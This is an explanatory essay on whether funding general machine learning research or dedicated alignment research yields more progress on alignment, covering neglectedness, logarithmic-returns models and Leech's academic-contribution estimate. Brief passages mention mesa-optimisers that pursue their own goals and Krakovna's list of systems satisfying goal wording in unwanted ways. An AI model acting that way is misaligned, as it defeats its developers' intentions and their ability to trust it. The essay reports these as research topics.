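# How returns to funding general machine learning research compare with alignment research over time

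## What is being compared when a funder weighs machine learning research against alignment research?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by training on data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Nearly all of today's well-known AI systems are built on it. AI alignment is the problem of getting such systems, especially very capable ones, to act reliably as the people who build and use them intend. A funder who wants to solve that problem can pay researchers to work on it directly. They can also fund machine learning research in general and count on some of the results to help with alignment.

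The better field to fund may change over time, because an extra million dollars has a different effect in a field of a few dozen people than in one of tens of thousands, and both fields have grown a great deal since philanthropists first took an interest in alignment. For both fields, "return" here means contribution to solving alignment, minus any harm from bringing powerful AI systems closer. Faster drug discovery or better translation may be excellent reasons to fund machine learning, but this comparison excludes them.

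### Two kinds of research and a blurred line between them

General machine learning research here means published research on learning systems that does not aim to make advanced AI safe. One classic product is backpropagation, a procedure for working out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can adjust the connections. Another is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers formalized both in universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts.

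Alignment research aims to make advanced AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Dewey (2017) describes the worry that they may not in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. One example of this research is debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that the judge can then decide a question they could not have settled alone. A more theoretical example is research on "mesa-optimisers", which studies how a trained system might come to pursue a goal of its own that only happened to match the intended goal during training. Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, counts both among the important products of dedicated safety work.

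The distinction here depends on the work's purpose, regardless of where it is done. Leech guesses that perhaps a third of dedicated safety work happens at universities, and that third is alignment research. He also points to Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which at the time worked on many topics useful for alignment without mentioning alignment. By this definition, most of the center's output was general research, despite its name.

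Some subjects fit both categories. Leech's standard example is robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or deliberately misleading. A commenter on his post, who was installing image-reading models in hospital radiology clinics, described having to develop further models to catch anomalous scans and check that each image showed the right body part in the right orientation. The hospital needs these checks for the product to work at all. But a very capable system that behaves well in tests and erratically in unfamiliar conditions is also an alignment problem, so the same robustness paper could plausibly come out of either budget.

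Interpretability, the study of why a model produces the outputs it does, has a similar split. In the discussion under *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one participant credited Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic with a disproportionate share of progress on mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering the computation inside a network). Someone replied that SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's individual predictions, came from academia. Sorting such work by its stated aim is workable but somewhat arbitrary, which makes every estimate of either field's size somewhat arbitrary too.

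### What one more dollar buys

The average return on research is total progress divided by total spending. The marginal return is the extra progress that one more unit of money or labor produces, given what the field already spends. A field can have a higher average return than another but a lower marginal return, as in this example with invented numbers.

| | Spent so far | Progress on alignment so far | Average per $1 million | Progress from the next $1 million |
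|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $10 million | 100 units | 10 units | 4 units |
| General machine learning research | $1,000 million | 500 units | 0.5 units | 0.1 units |

General research has contributed five times as much to alignment in total, but the next million would achieve forty times as much if spent on alignment research. If alignment researchers had used up their good ideas, so that their next million bought only 0.05 units, general research would be the better purchase, even though neither field's history had changed. A funder needs the last column, which shows what the next million would buy, but nobody can work that out from a set of accounts.

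The counterfactual value of a grant is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Even where marginal returns are high, a grant can achieve nothing if it pays for work that would have been done anyway. A participant in the discussion under *The role of academia in AI Safety* gave the example of a donor who endows a university chair in the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). The participant suspected that the university would spend the money on whatever its professors would have been doing anyway and mention "AGI safety" in the press release. A grant for a particular project under a particular professor is easier to judge, because the donor can ask whether that project would otherwise exist.

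If a project has a 70 percent chance of finding the same money elsewhere (another invented number), a grant to it has an expected counterfactual value of 30 percent of what the project is worth, plus whatever good the other funder does with the money it saves. This discount seems larger for general machine learning, since governments and companies already pay for so much of it. It can also apply to alignment research. Transformer reports that AI companies increasingly do the work of making models safe themselves, so a donor may pay for something that a company would have funded.

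Neglectedness is a way of guessing at the marginal return without measuring it. The term refers to how few resources a problem already receives. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact, splits the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

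When the factors, which are scale, solvability and neglectedness in that order, are multiplied together, the intermediate quantities cancel and leave good done per dollar. Neglectedness matters because an extra $1 million enlarges a $10 million field by 10 percent but a $1 billion field by only 0.1 percent. The reasoning is that people take the best opportunities first, so those who arrive later find less to do.

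In the organization's 2017 profile of AI risk, Robert Wiblin put annual funding at about $10 million and guessed that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1 percent. If the effect is proportional for small changes, an extra $1 million would have removed roughly 0.1 percent of the risk. Had the field been spending $100 million, with the same 1 percent reduction per doubling, the extra $1 million would have removed only 0.01 percent. This calculation is only an illustration.

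A small field is a sign of a high marginal return only if returns diminish. *Against neglectedness* argues that if solving a problem requires a single breakthrough, and that breakthrough takes a fixed amount of work, then every hour contributes equally, no matter how many hours came before.

### How general research reaches alignment

Money spent on general machine learning research can produce spillover, which is progress on alignment that comes from research done for other reasons. Leech lists several cases. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from how they behave, gave alignment researchers a way to think about how machines could learn human values. Adversarial training, in which a model practices on inputs designed to make it fail, was later used in debate, an alignment technique.

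The money also pays for training people and building tools. A doctoral student who learns to run careful experiments on image classifiers may later move to alignment, and software for training networks is equally useful in both fields. Leech thinks that dedicated safety research is short of people who can guide juniors, and that universities have many more of them. The value of their guidance depends on whether it transfers to safety research. One commenter doubted that senior academics would necessarily have useful things to say about safety research. In the discussion under *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a defender of universities expected graduate students there to get better mentoring on average but to work mostly on irrelevant problems.

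Capability acceleration counts against general research, which may bring more powerful AI systems sooner and leave less time to make them safe. A single project on robustness might give alignment researchers methods to build on and train two students, but also remove an obstacle to deploying a stronger system. The return that matters to the funder is the benefits minus the harm.

### The dispute

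In the 2010s the case for funding alignment relied heavily on its neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) called work on the risks from superintelligent machines "mostly neglected", with total funding well under $10 million a year. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave high neglectedness as one of three reasons for his foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, to make the subject a major priority. In 2017 Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on making AI safe, and that the world spent over 100 times as much on speeding up AI development.

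*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives the most detailed early count of spending: $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at two organizations, then about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, with a loose forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. The field was tiny, but its spending was roughly doubling every year. Much of the early writing uses "AI safety" to include strategy and policy work, so spending on alignment research alone was smaller. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) estimates that the workforce had reached about 400 full-time equivalents (part-time work added up into whole jobs) by January 2023, with a range of 200 to 1,000 and about three quarters of them on technical research.

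The 2017 funding count covered only organizations explicitly trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe from superintelligent machines. It left out mainstream computer scientists who worked on verification, transparency and similar subjects for other reasons, because their relevance and budgets were much harder to assess. This was a reasonable way to keep the count manageable, but the figure did not measure the total amount of useful work.

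The 80,000 Hours framework uses the term "indirect effort" for work that helps solve a problem while pursuing other aims. It gives the example of ageing, where very little money goes directly to research on preventing the causes, and most of the progress probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. The organization usually leaves indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and adjusts for it under solvability, because if other people have already tried many of the promising approaches, doubling the direct effort will solve less of what remains. This correction is sound in principle, but it requires knowing how much the indirect effort has achieved.

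In 2020 Leech, then a doctoral student, objected that the early figures made alignment look more neglected than it was. He argued that academia is so large that its relevant research contributed at least the same order of magnitude as the dedicated field, even after a heavy discount for work aimed at something else. A commenter replied that past machine learning research had probably helped a good deal, but expected "the returns to general academia to diminish much faster" than the returns to dedicated safety research as machine learning spread into new directions.

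Both claims could hold in the invented example above, because Leech's is mainly about the size of a contribution and the commenter's is about its trend. Leech said his result probably left alignment's priority as a cause unchanged. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours added in the same discussion that most problems receive indirect help, so this help lowers alignment's rank among causes only if alignment receives more of it than the others do. That matters to someone choosing between alignment and, say, climate change. It is less useful to a funder who has already chosen alignment and is deciding whether to give the next million to a machine learning department or an alignment group. The commenter's claim matters more than Leech's for that decision, but he offered it as an expectation, without data.

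No one has measured the two returns on a common scale. Dollars are a poor unit because, as *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* points out, a researcher who moves from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI may cost about ten times as much without producing ten times as much. Leech used headcounts because they were relatively easy to get, but he conceded that intellectual impact does not rise in proportion to the number of people. He later wrote that his model could be extremely useful if someone could replace the headcount with any proxy at all for productivity on the real problem.

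## Why would the return to research fall as a field grows?

Taking the best opportunities first would explain why returns fall, but not how fast. If a field has grown tenfold, another million dollars might achieve half, a tenth or a hundredth of what it would have before, and a funder would act differently in each case.

Nobody can measure progress in the two fields on a common scale, so most reasoning about how fast returns fall relies on simple models. Much of it goes back to models that Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out in a series of essays that began in 2014. His rule is that the marginal return is inversely proportional to total past spending, so doubling the total halves the value of the next dollar. Each doubling of total resources therefore produces the same amount of progress, a pattern called logarithmic returns.

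### One problem of unknown difficulty

Some large tasks, such as giving every child a laptop, have a fairly predictable cost because people know what one laptop costs. Nobody has a similar basis for estimating the cost of developing an economical fusion reactor or a precise written description of human values, so an estimate for either could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Cotton-Barratt starts with a heavily simplified model of a single problem, such as fusion. The problem has a difficulty, D, and spending on it achieves nothing until the total reaches D, when the problem is completely solved. The funder does not know D, even roughly. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this kind of ignorance is that, for any amount X, you would put no more than a 30 percent chance on D lying between X and ten times X.

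On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the amount by ten, the beliefs of someone this uncertain form a wide and fairly flat hump. Cotton-Barratt replaces the hump with a box. The probability is level between x, the smallest amount that could plausibly solve the problem, and y, the largest. The chance that the field has succeeded by the time its total spending reaches z is then the fraction of the box that lies below z:

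chance of success by z = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving a problem could cost anywhere from $1 million to $10 billion. That range contains four tenfold steps, so each step has a 25 percent chance of containing the solution. Raising spending from $1 million to $10 million gives a 25 percent chance of success, and so does raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion, which costs a thousand times as much.

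The marginal return is the slope of this curve. If w is the width of the box, ln(y ÷ x), then:

chance of success from one more unit at z = 1 ÷ (z × w)

This is how the problem looks before anyone starts. A funder who arrives later also knows that the field has spent z and failed, which rules out every difficulty below z. The remaining probability has to fill a narrower box, so the chance goes up a little:

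chance of success from one more unit after failing up to z = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ z))

In these formulas, z is all spending to date, not the annual budget, and it can change quickly in a fast-growing field. In the early count of AI safety funding, the spending forecast for 2017 would have nearly doubled the total from the previous three years. If the first marginal formula applied and spending before those three years was negligible, the value of an extra dollar would have fallen by almost half in one year.

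### Starting from even less knowledge

The box requires a guess at the upper limit, y. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, suggested a model that does without one. They wanted to predict when researchers would first see a clear path to artificial general intelligence, which they compared to a plane starting to taxi toward the runway. Their answer was a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail in which very large values remain possible. Applied to the difficulty of a problem, it gives:

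chance of success from one more unit after failing up to z = α ÷ z

The number α controls the thickness of the tail. With a small α, the problem is more likely to be extremely hard.

The table applies the formulas to the invented problem above, with α set at 0.15 so that the first row is similar in each case. Each entry is the approximate chance that the next $1 million solves the problem.

| Total spent so far | Box, judged before work began | Box, after failure so far | Pareto, after failure so far |
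|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| $100 million | 0.11% | 0.22% | 0.15% |
| $1 billion | 0.011% | 0.043% | 0.015% |

The Pareto chance falls a hundredfold between the top and bottom rows, while the updated box falls only about 33-fold because it has an upper limit, y, of $10 billion. As failures accumulate, the same total probability has to fit into a shrinking range below that limit. Past about 37 percent of y, the updated chance starts to rise. Few people would be confident enough in their upper limit to take that rise seriously, but Cotton-Barratt thought people could still guess y more sensibly than α, which has no everyday meaning.

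Fallenstein and Mennen gave several justifications for assuming that the difficulty of a problem follows a Pareto distribution. One is dimensional analysis. A person who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should hold the same beliefs whether they count in dollars or in millions of dollars, and only a power law has that property. Another is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. After n failures and no successes, the estimated chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). For large n that is close to 1/n, which is the Pareto formula with α equal to 1.

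Mathematics also provides a little evidence. A footnote in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* cites data on how long conjectures take to be proved. Mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year, while the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially. Together, these imply that the total effort needed to prove a conjecture follows a Pareto distribution, with α equal to the yearly rate of proof divided by the growth rate of effort. If mathematicians proved 1 percent a year and total effort grew by 3 percent (invented figures), α would be about a third. But conjectures are unusually well-defined problems, and alignment researchers do not yet agree on what would count as a solution to theirs.

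Cotton-Barratt saw two problems with using a Pareto distribution. First, it implies that a solution will certainly arrive if people keep spending, but some problems are impossible. A funder can handle this by multiplying the result by the probability that a solution exists. Second, it implies a real chance of success at any moment, but another $100 clearly won't produce a fusion reactor today. He argued that the second problem matters less than it seems, because a funder should care about how the extra money changes the whole course of the work, including the years when success is plausible.

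More specific knowledge about a project can make either model wrong. If a project has a routine part that will cost 1,000 units, the first 1,000 units cannot finish it. If people already know a slow, dull method that is certain to work for 100,000 units, the probability of success spikes at 100,000. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* keeps the basic approach but adds some knowledge. It uses the time, researchers and computing power that have gone into developing AGI, and the fact that nobody had succeeded by the end of 2020, to estimate when AGI will arrive.

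### A field with many problems

A research field usually has many problems, and Cotton-Barratt argued that its returns should also be roughly logarithmic. He called this the law of logarithmic returns, using "law" in the loose sense of Moore's law. This is a stronger claim than the one about a single problem, where the breakthrough comes all at once and the smooth curve describes only a funder's uncertainty. Across a whole field, the curve should be visible in the record of what researchers achieved.

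The law holds only if the problems' difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude and hard problems are not systematically more or less valuable than easy ones. It also requires that no single discovery be worth far more than the rest, because progress would jump when that discovery was made. For a field with such a discovery, Cotton-Barratt recommends going back to the model of a single problem.

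Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each (again, invented figures). The three groups cost $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion in total. Since value does not depend on difficulty, each group is worth about the same, so the same amount of progress costs ten times as much with each successive group.

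This assumes that researchers take the easiest problems first, which makes sense if they know how hard the problems are but not how valuable. If they knew both, they would start with the problems that offered the most benefit per dollar, and if they knew neither, they might work on all of them in parallel with equal resources. Real researchers are somewhere in between, so Cotton-Barratt checked whether the law held at both extremes.

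Logarithmic returns are still a fairly good approximation when researchers work on every problem in parallel. The main example has 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest has difficulty 1 and each of the others is 1.05 times as hard as the one before, so the hardest has difficulty 125. Raising total spending from 200 units to 1,000 cuts the marginal return to about a quarter, compared with a fifth if returns were exactly logarithmic.

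After 200 units, the field has solved 16 problems and put about 2.1 units into each of the other 84. The next solution requires 5 percent more for each of those, a total of about 8.7 units. After 1,000 units, the field has solved 58 problems and put about 16 units into each of the other 42, so the next solution costs about 34 units. Spending on each unsolved problem has risen almost eightfold, but the field is dividing its money among half as many problems. Working on the easiest problems first, which is the best order here because the benefits are equal, would cut the return to between a quarter and a fifth.

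The gap from logarithmic returns widens as the list of problems runs out. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the marginal return would halve if returns were logarithmic, but with parallel work it falls by a factor of only 1.4. When Cotton-Barratt extended the list to 200 problems, so that 2,000 units was no longer close to the end, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He suspected that the distortion was mostly an artifact of the fixed list, because in most fields the number of open questions grows as people work on them.

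New questions can also bring new easy problems. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), an essay on common errors in back-of-the-envelope comparisons of causes, gives the example of fracking, which opened up new oil and gas deposits after the industry had used up many of its best sites. A new research method could similarly make more problems tractable. Returns would then fall more slowly or rise for a while, and total past spending would be a poor guide to the return on the next dollar.

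### Steady progress from fast-growing effort

If returns to research are logarithmic, each doubling of a field's resources produces the same amount of progress. Resources that grow exponentially double at regular intervals, so they should produce progress at a constant rate, which people can check against history.

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that the number of first-rate discoveries rose linearly while the resources of science rose exponentially, and inferred that returns must be logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt reached the same law through his own model before learning of Rescher's work. He also cited new drugs in the United States, where the number of approvals stayed roughly linear over time despite exponentially rising spending, though he admitted that other causes might explain part of that pattern.

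A researcher can also use the rule to calibrate the law for a particular field. In Cotton-Barratt's example, if investment in medical research grows by 3 percent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, then each 3 percent increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months of healthy life. This attributes the whole gain to research. The calculation is difficult for alignment because nobody has a measure of progress equivalent to life expectancy.

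How fast returns appear to fall depends heavily on how progress is measured. In manufacturing, each doubling of total production tends to cut the cost of an item by a fixed percentage. Cotton-Barratt explained this with the same law, assuming that the number of breakthroughs grows logarithmically with production but each one multiplies efficiency. Two improvements that would each halve the cost then cut it to a quarter together, and exponential growth in production gives exponential growth in efficiency, as with Moore's law for computer chips. On this account, computer chips and drug research obey the same law of diminishing returns, and the chip industry appears to be doing better because people measure its progress in multiples. The same ambiguity affects measurements of machine learning's productivity.

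The best historical test is *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001), which compared the number of people working in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the number of first-rate contributors in each discipline. The logarithmic law fitted once the disciplines had matured. In their early phases, the number of first-rate contributors seemed to follow the square root of the workforce more closely.

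A field's marginal return falls by half when the field doubles in size under the logarithmic law, but only when it quadruples under a square-root law. If alignment is still in the early phase that mathematics and physics went through, its returns may be falling more slowly than its growth suggests. But the rate of progress in Wagner-Döbler's data fluctuated a great deal, and new formulas and theorems showed constant or increasing returns. Only the higher grades of achievement became harder to obtain. Cotton-Barratt was also unsure whether the number of eminent contributors was a good measure of progress.

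### A general formula for falling returns

A single formula covers both laws and the cases around them:

marginal return = c × z^(−η)

Here c is a constant and η (eta) is the speed of the decline. Economists call such curves isoelastic because a 1 percent increase in spending lowers the marginal return by about η percent, however large the field is. If η is 0, returns do not diminish. A value of 0.5 gives the square-root law, and 1 gives logarithmic returns.

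The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) gives an example from Karnofsky, who guessed that, within the range of funding he was considering, giving an organization ten times as much money might accomplish only about twice as much. If this held at all scales, η would be about 0.7. The next table, which is only arithmetic, shows how much of a field's marginal return would remain after the field had grown.

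| Growth in total resources | η = 0.5 (square root) | η = 0.7 (Karnofsky's guess) | η = 1 (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 71% | 62% | 50% |
| 10 times | 32% | 20% | 10% |
| 100 times | 10% | 4% | 1% |

After a field has grown a hundredfold, the values in the two outer columns differ by a factor of ten. So whether one field's returns have fallen further than another's depends on η as well as on how much each field has grown.

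Returns would be isoelastic if a funder always took the best opportunity available and mediocre opportunities outnumbered excellent ones in a regular way. Suppose that halving the required quality always multiplies the number of opportunities that qualify by the same factor. If that factor is two, doubling the spending halves the quality of the next opportunity, which is the logarithmic case. If it is four, spending can quadruple before the quality halves, and η is 0.5. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) treated opportunities as isoelastic in a spreadsheet for dividing money between causes, but this was a modeling choice and provides no evidence about the value of η for research.

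### From the chance of success to the value of a dollar

To turn a chance of success into a value per dollar, Cotton-Barratt assumes that other people are already working on the problem and will probably solve it eventually. An extra dollar then makes the solution come slightly sooner.

Suppose everyone else spends R this year, and their annual spending grows at a rate f. If the solution would otherwise come in n years, annual spending will by then be R × (1 + f)^n, so an extra dollar now brings the solution forward by 1 ÷ (R × (1 + f)^n) of a year. If having the solution for a year is worth B, the gain is B ÷ (R × (1 + f)^n).

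The funder does not know which year it will be. But when annual spending grows at a steady rate, total spending does too, so the field covers an equal distance along the logarithmic scale every year. Let p be the probability of success by the time total spending reaches y. The chance of success in any one year is then about p × f ÷ ln(y ÷ z). Multiplying this by the gain for each year and adding up the years gives a series whose sum is close to 1 ÷ f, provided that growth is slow and y is far away. The growth rate cancels, which leaves:

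value per dollar ≈ (B × p) ÷ (R × ln(y ÷ z))

Cotton-Barratt applied this method to fusion research. He assumed the world spends $5 billion a year on it, a working reactor would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50 percent chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's level. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the estimate is 1,000 × 0.5 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit for each dollar. Because the inputs were rough guesses, he offered the result as a reason to do a more careful calculation.

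The estimate is more sensitive to errors in the size of the benefit than to errors in the amount of work remaining. If the benefit is a tenth as large, the estimate also falls to a tenth, about $2. If the 50 percent chance requires 10,000 times today's total instead of 100 times, the estimate falls only by half, to about $11, because it depends on the logarithm of that multiple. This helps because the amount of work remaining is usually the hardest input to guess.

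The formula also has the same three parts as the 80,000 Hours framework. B is the scale of the problem, 1 ÷ R is its neglectedness, and p ÷ ln(y ÷ z) corresponds to its solvability, often called tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework, so he took the match as some evidence that the framework was sound. The match also let him put a number on tractability, the vaguest of the three. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes Open Philanthropy's use of the three factors more modestly, as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness where a direct estimate is too difficult or error-prone.

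The derivation assumes that other funders do not react to the extra dollar. In practice they might follow a successful grant with more money, or decide the field no longer needs theirs. The formula also leaves out the money other people save when the work finishes early, though Cotton-Barratt thought including it would rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two. He guessed that his modeling assumptions together introduced an error of a factor of two or three in most cases.

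Alignment may not fit the formula as well. A fusion reactor that arrives ten years late is still worth having, but an alignment method that arrives after the systems it was meant for may be worth much less. If there is a deadline, the value of research depends on how much it raises the chance of success before then. In the box model, a dollar spent at any time before the deadline adds one dollar to the final total, so its value depends on how large that total will be rather than on the field's size today. *ITN 201* lists ignoring future investment as one way people exaggerate neglectedness, and this mistake is especially easy to make with a rapidly growing field.

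### What if progress comes all at once?

Returns fall in Cotton-Barratt's model because the amount of work needed is uncertain. The model already assumes that the breakthrough comes all at once, as does the objection in *Against neglectedness* that every hour counts equally toward it. Suppose a funder's best single guess for the invented problem, which could cost from $1 million to $10 billion, is $1 billion, and others will spend $990 million. If that guess were certain to be right, the last $10 million would be worth as much as the whole solution. With the uncertainty included, it raises the chance of success by about 0.11 percentage points.

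The objection is much stronger when people know roughly how hard the problem is. Suppose they are sure that solving it will cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and consider every amount in that range equally likely. Before the work starts, each $10 million in the range has a 2 percent chance of completing the solution. If the field has spent $900 million without success, the next $10 million has a 10 percent chance, so the return has risen. The disagreement is therefore about how uncertain the difficulty is. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable assumption when the difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, but a badly wrong one when people know it to within a factor of two.

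A commenter on the essay about the 100-fold range makes the same point with the COVID vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on a vaccine when the disease appeared, but going from $1 million to $2 million would not have given an appreciable chance of solving the problem, as going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have, because neither of the smaller sums could pay for distribution to billions of people. The commenter describes logarithmic returns as essentially an ignorance prior, a starting point for someone who does not yet understand the structure of the problem.

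Alignment looks more like a problem of unknown difficulty than like vaccine distribution. Another commenter estimates that 20 researchers working 20 hours a week for five years would have put in 100,000 hours, and notes that the field had reached no consensus on a solution. Nobody knows whether a solution needs ten times that effort or ten thousand times. Some of the work, such as building a known safeguard into a product, may be more predictable, and the logarithmic rule would fit that work poorly.

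### How much can tractability vary?

If returns are logarithmic, there seems to be a limit on how much tractability can differ between problems. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* defines tractability as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would be expected to solve, and takes 10 percent as a baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10 percent. The essay says most solvable problems are easier than this, and suggests that 1,000 times the resources would give much better odds than 10 percent even for proving the Riemann hypothesis. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but such problems are rare, so tractability varies by a factor of about 100 across most problems.

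If the argument is right, a funder can mostly compare scale and neglectedness, which can differ by factors of thousands or more, and worry less about tractability. But the essay lists several exceptions. Returns on some problems are far from logarithmic. Clearing a pile of trash, for example, costs about the same for each truckload. Other problems may be impossible to solve, or there may be no plan for solving them. Teleportation is neglected, for example, but a donor would have nothing useful to fund.

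One commenter thinks that extreme neglectedness is often a warning. They had investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause and could not find any organizations working on it, so there was nowhere to send the money. In a field this young, the first grants may have to pay for founding institutions before they can pay for research, so the return could start low and rise. Another reader asked whether the argument assumed its conclusion. The essay's author answered that it instead assumed that tractability does not change much as a problem becomes less neglected, and that the conclusion follows from this. That answer is fair, but it means the factor of 100 is only as reliable as the assumption that returns are logarithmic.

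*ITN 201* shows how the rule can go wrong. Suppose a cause consists of vaccinating 100 people, and someone redefines it to include another 100,000 who live in a war zone and are almost impossible to reach. The cause is now about a thousand times more important, and it still looks neglected because hardly anyone is working on the added part. If the rule caps the loss of tractability at a factor of 100, the cause now appears ten times better, although the next dollar would go to the same people as before. An approach can also have a limit on what it can achieve. The essay gives the example of technical alignment research, which its author does not expect to bring the danger from rogue AI agents close to zero at any level of funding.

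The same essay warns against defining a problem broadly when judging its importance but narrowly when counting the people who work on it. Its example is improving institutional decision-making. The benefits of success include everything that would follow from institutions making better decisions, but counting only the people who use that label for their work leaves out nearly everyone who helps institutions make them.

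A funder might make the same mistake with alignment by crediting the field with the full benefit of a solution but counting only dedicated researchers' work as past effort. If academic research had contributed exactly as much as the dedicated field, as Leech's estimate allows, and both had used up the same easy problems, the effective total would be twice the dedicated effort. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar for alignment would then be worth half of what the dedicated count implies.

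## How much does general machine learning research contribute to alignment?

The idea that academia has contributed about as much to alignment as the dedicated field comes from a model Gavin Leech built in 2020. Most of the model's inputs are guesses, and changing one or two of them can make academic research look far more or far less important than dedicated work.

### Leech's estimate

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* starts with a headcount. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. To find the part of their work that helps with alignment, he used four percentages:

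- C is the share of AI research that goes into capabilities, meaning what systems can do.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety research that also helps long-term safety, which here means controlling AGI.

The safety-relevant share of all academic AI research, SR, is then:

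SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

In this model, capabilities research helps alignment only if it helps short-term safety and the result carries over to AGI, so the formula multiplies its share by both CS and SL. Short-term safety research only has to carry over to AGI, so the formula multiplies its share by SL alone. If nothing learned from today's systems applied to AGI, SL would be zero and so would academia's contribution, however many academics there were.

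The "mid-term safety hypothesis" is Leech's name for the belief that at least some of this work will carry over. In his weaker version, the work might help in other ways, such as persuading people that there is a problem. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher, keeps a list of cases where AI systems satisfied the wording of their goals in ways nobody wanted, and Leech found it helpful when talking to skeptical specialists.

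Finally, he applied a deliberately high discount of 80 percent, counting a unit of relevant academic work as a fifth of a unit of work aimed explicitly at AGI. He also left out non-technical research and all of industry, which published about 10 percent as many AI papers as academia. He still estimated that academia's contribution was of the same order of magnitude as the dedicated field's.

Leech admits that none of the four percentages is obvious. Suppose, with invented values, that 90,000 academics work on AI, that 80 percent of their research goes into capabilities and 10 percent into short-term safety, and that CS and SL are both 10 percent. Then:

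SR = (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.018

The relevant work is equivalent to that of 1.8 percent of 90,000 researchers, or 1,620, and the discount reduces that to 324. Larks's review of the 2019 safety literature covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or close to the dedicated field. On these numbers, academia contributes about three times as much as dedicated researchers. The next table shows the results when only CS and SL change.

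| Invented values | Relevant researchers | After the 80% discount | Compared with 110 dedicated researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS 10%, SL 10% | 1,620 | 324 | 2.9 times |
| CS 10%, SL 1% | 162 | 32 | 0.3 times |
| CS 3%, SL 3% | 335 | 67 | 0.6 times |
| CS 30%, SL 30% | 9,180 | 1,836 | 17 times |

All four sets of guesses seem defensible, but their results differ by a factor of more than 50. Leech called his own range vast and urged readers to enter their own values before drawing conclusions. He later commented that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

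The total contribution can also be large even if each researcher contributes very little. In the example, 90,000 academics contribute as much to alignment as 324 dedicated researchers, so it takes about 280 academics to match one dedicated researcher. The relevance share, which is the alignment value of one unit of general research as a fraction of the value of one unit of dedicated research, is therefore 0.36 percent.

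If a funder could pick out the relevant work in advance, each grant would be worth more than 50 times as much. The relevance share of that work is 20 percent, so five academics would match one dedicated researcher. These figures are averages over work already under way, and the next grant could be worth more or less. But they show why Leech's conclusion about the size of academia's contribution gives little support to funding machine learning departments indiscriminately.

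### What academic research has produced

If the model is roughly right, there should be many academic results that matter for alignment. Leech looked for some and found nine. Apart from inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial training, they include:

- AIXI (2000), a theoretical description of an optimal reinforcement learning agent
- Gödel machines (2003), an idealized case of a system that improves itself and verifies each improvement
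- empowerment (2005), a way of measuring how much control an agent has over its surroundings
- imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying demonstrations
- TAMER (2009) and active reward learning (2014), methods for learning what to do from human feedback

He then named two products of the dedicated field that seemed more significant than any of these: mesa-optimiser research and CAIS, an account of advanced AI as a collection of specialized services. Both came from Larks's review of a single year, which covered about 50 paper-sized pieces of work.

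Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that nine academic results in two decades, compared with two better ones from the other group in a year, did not fit Leech's claim about the groups' relative productivity. Leech answered that the nine were only those he had happened across, and that if even he could think of nine, there were probably many more. That is reasonable, but a list compiled this way can't show how productive either group is.

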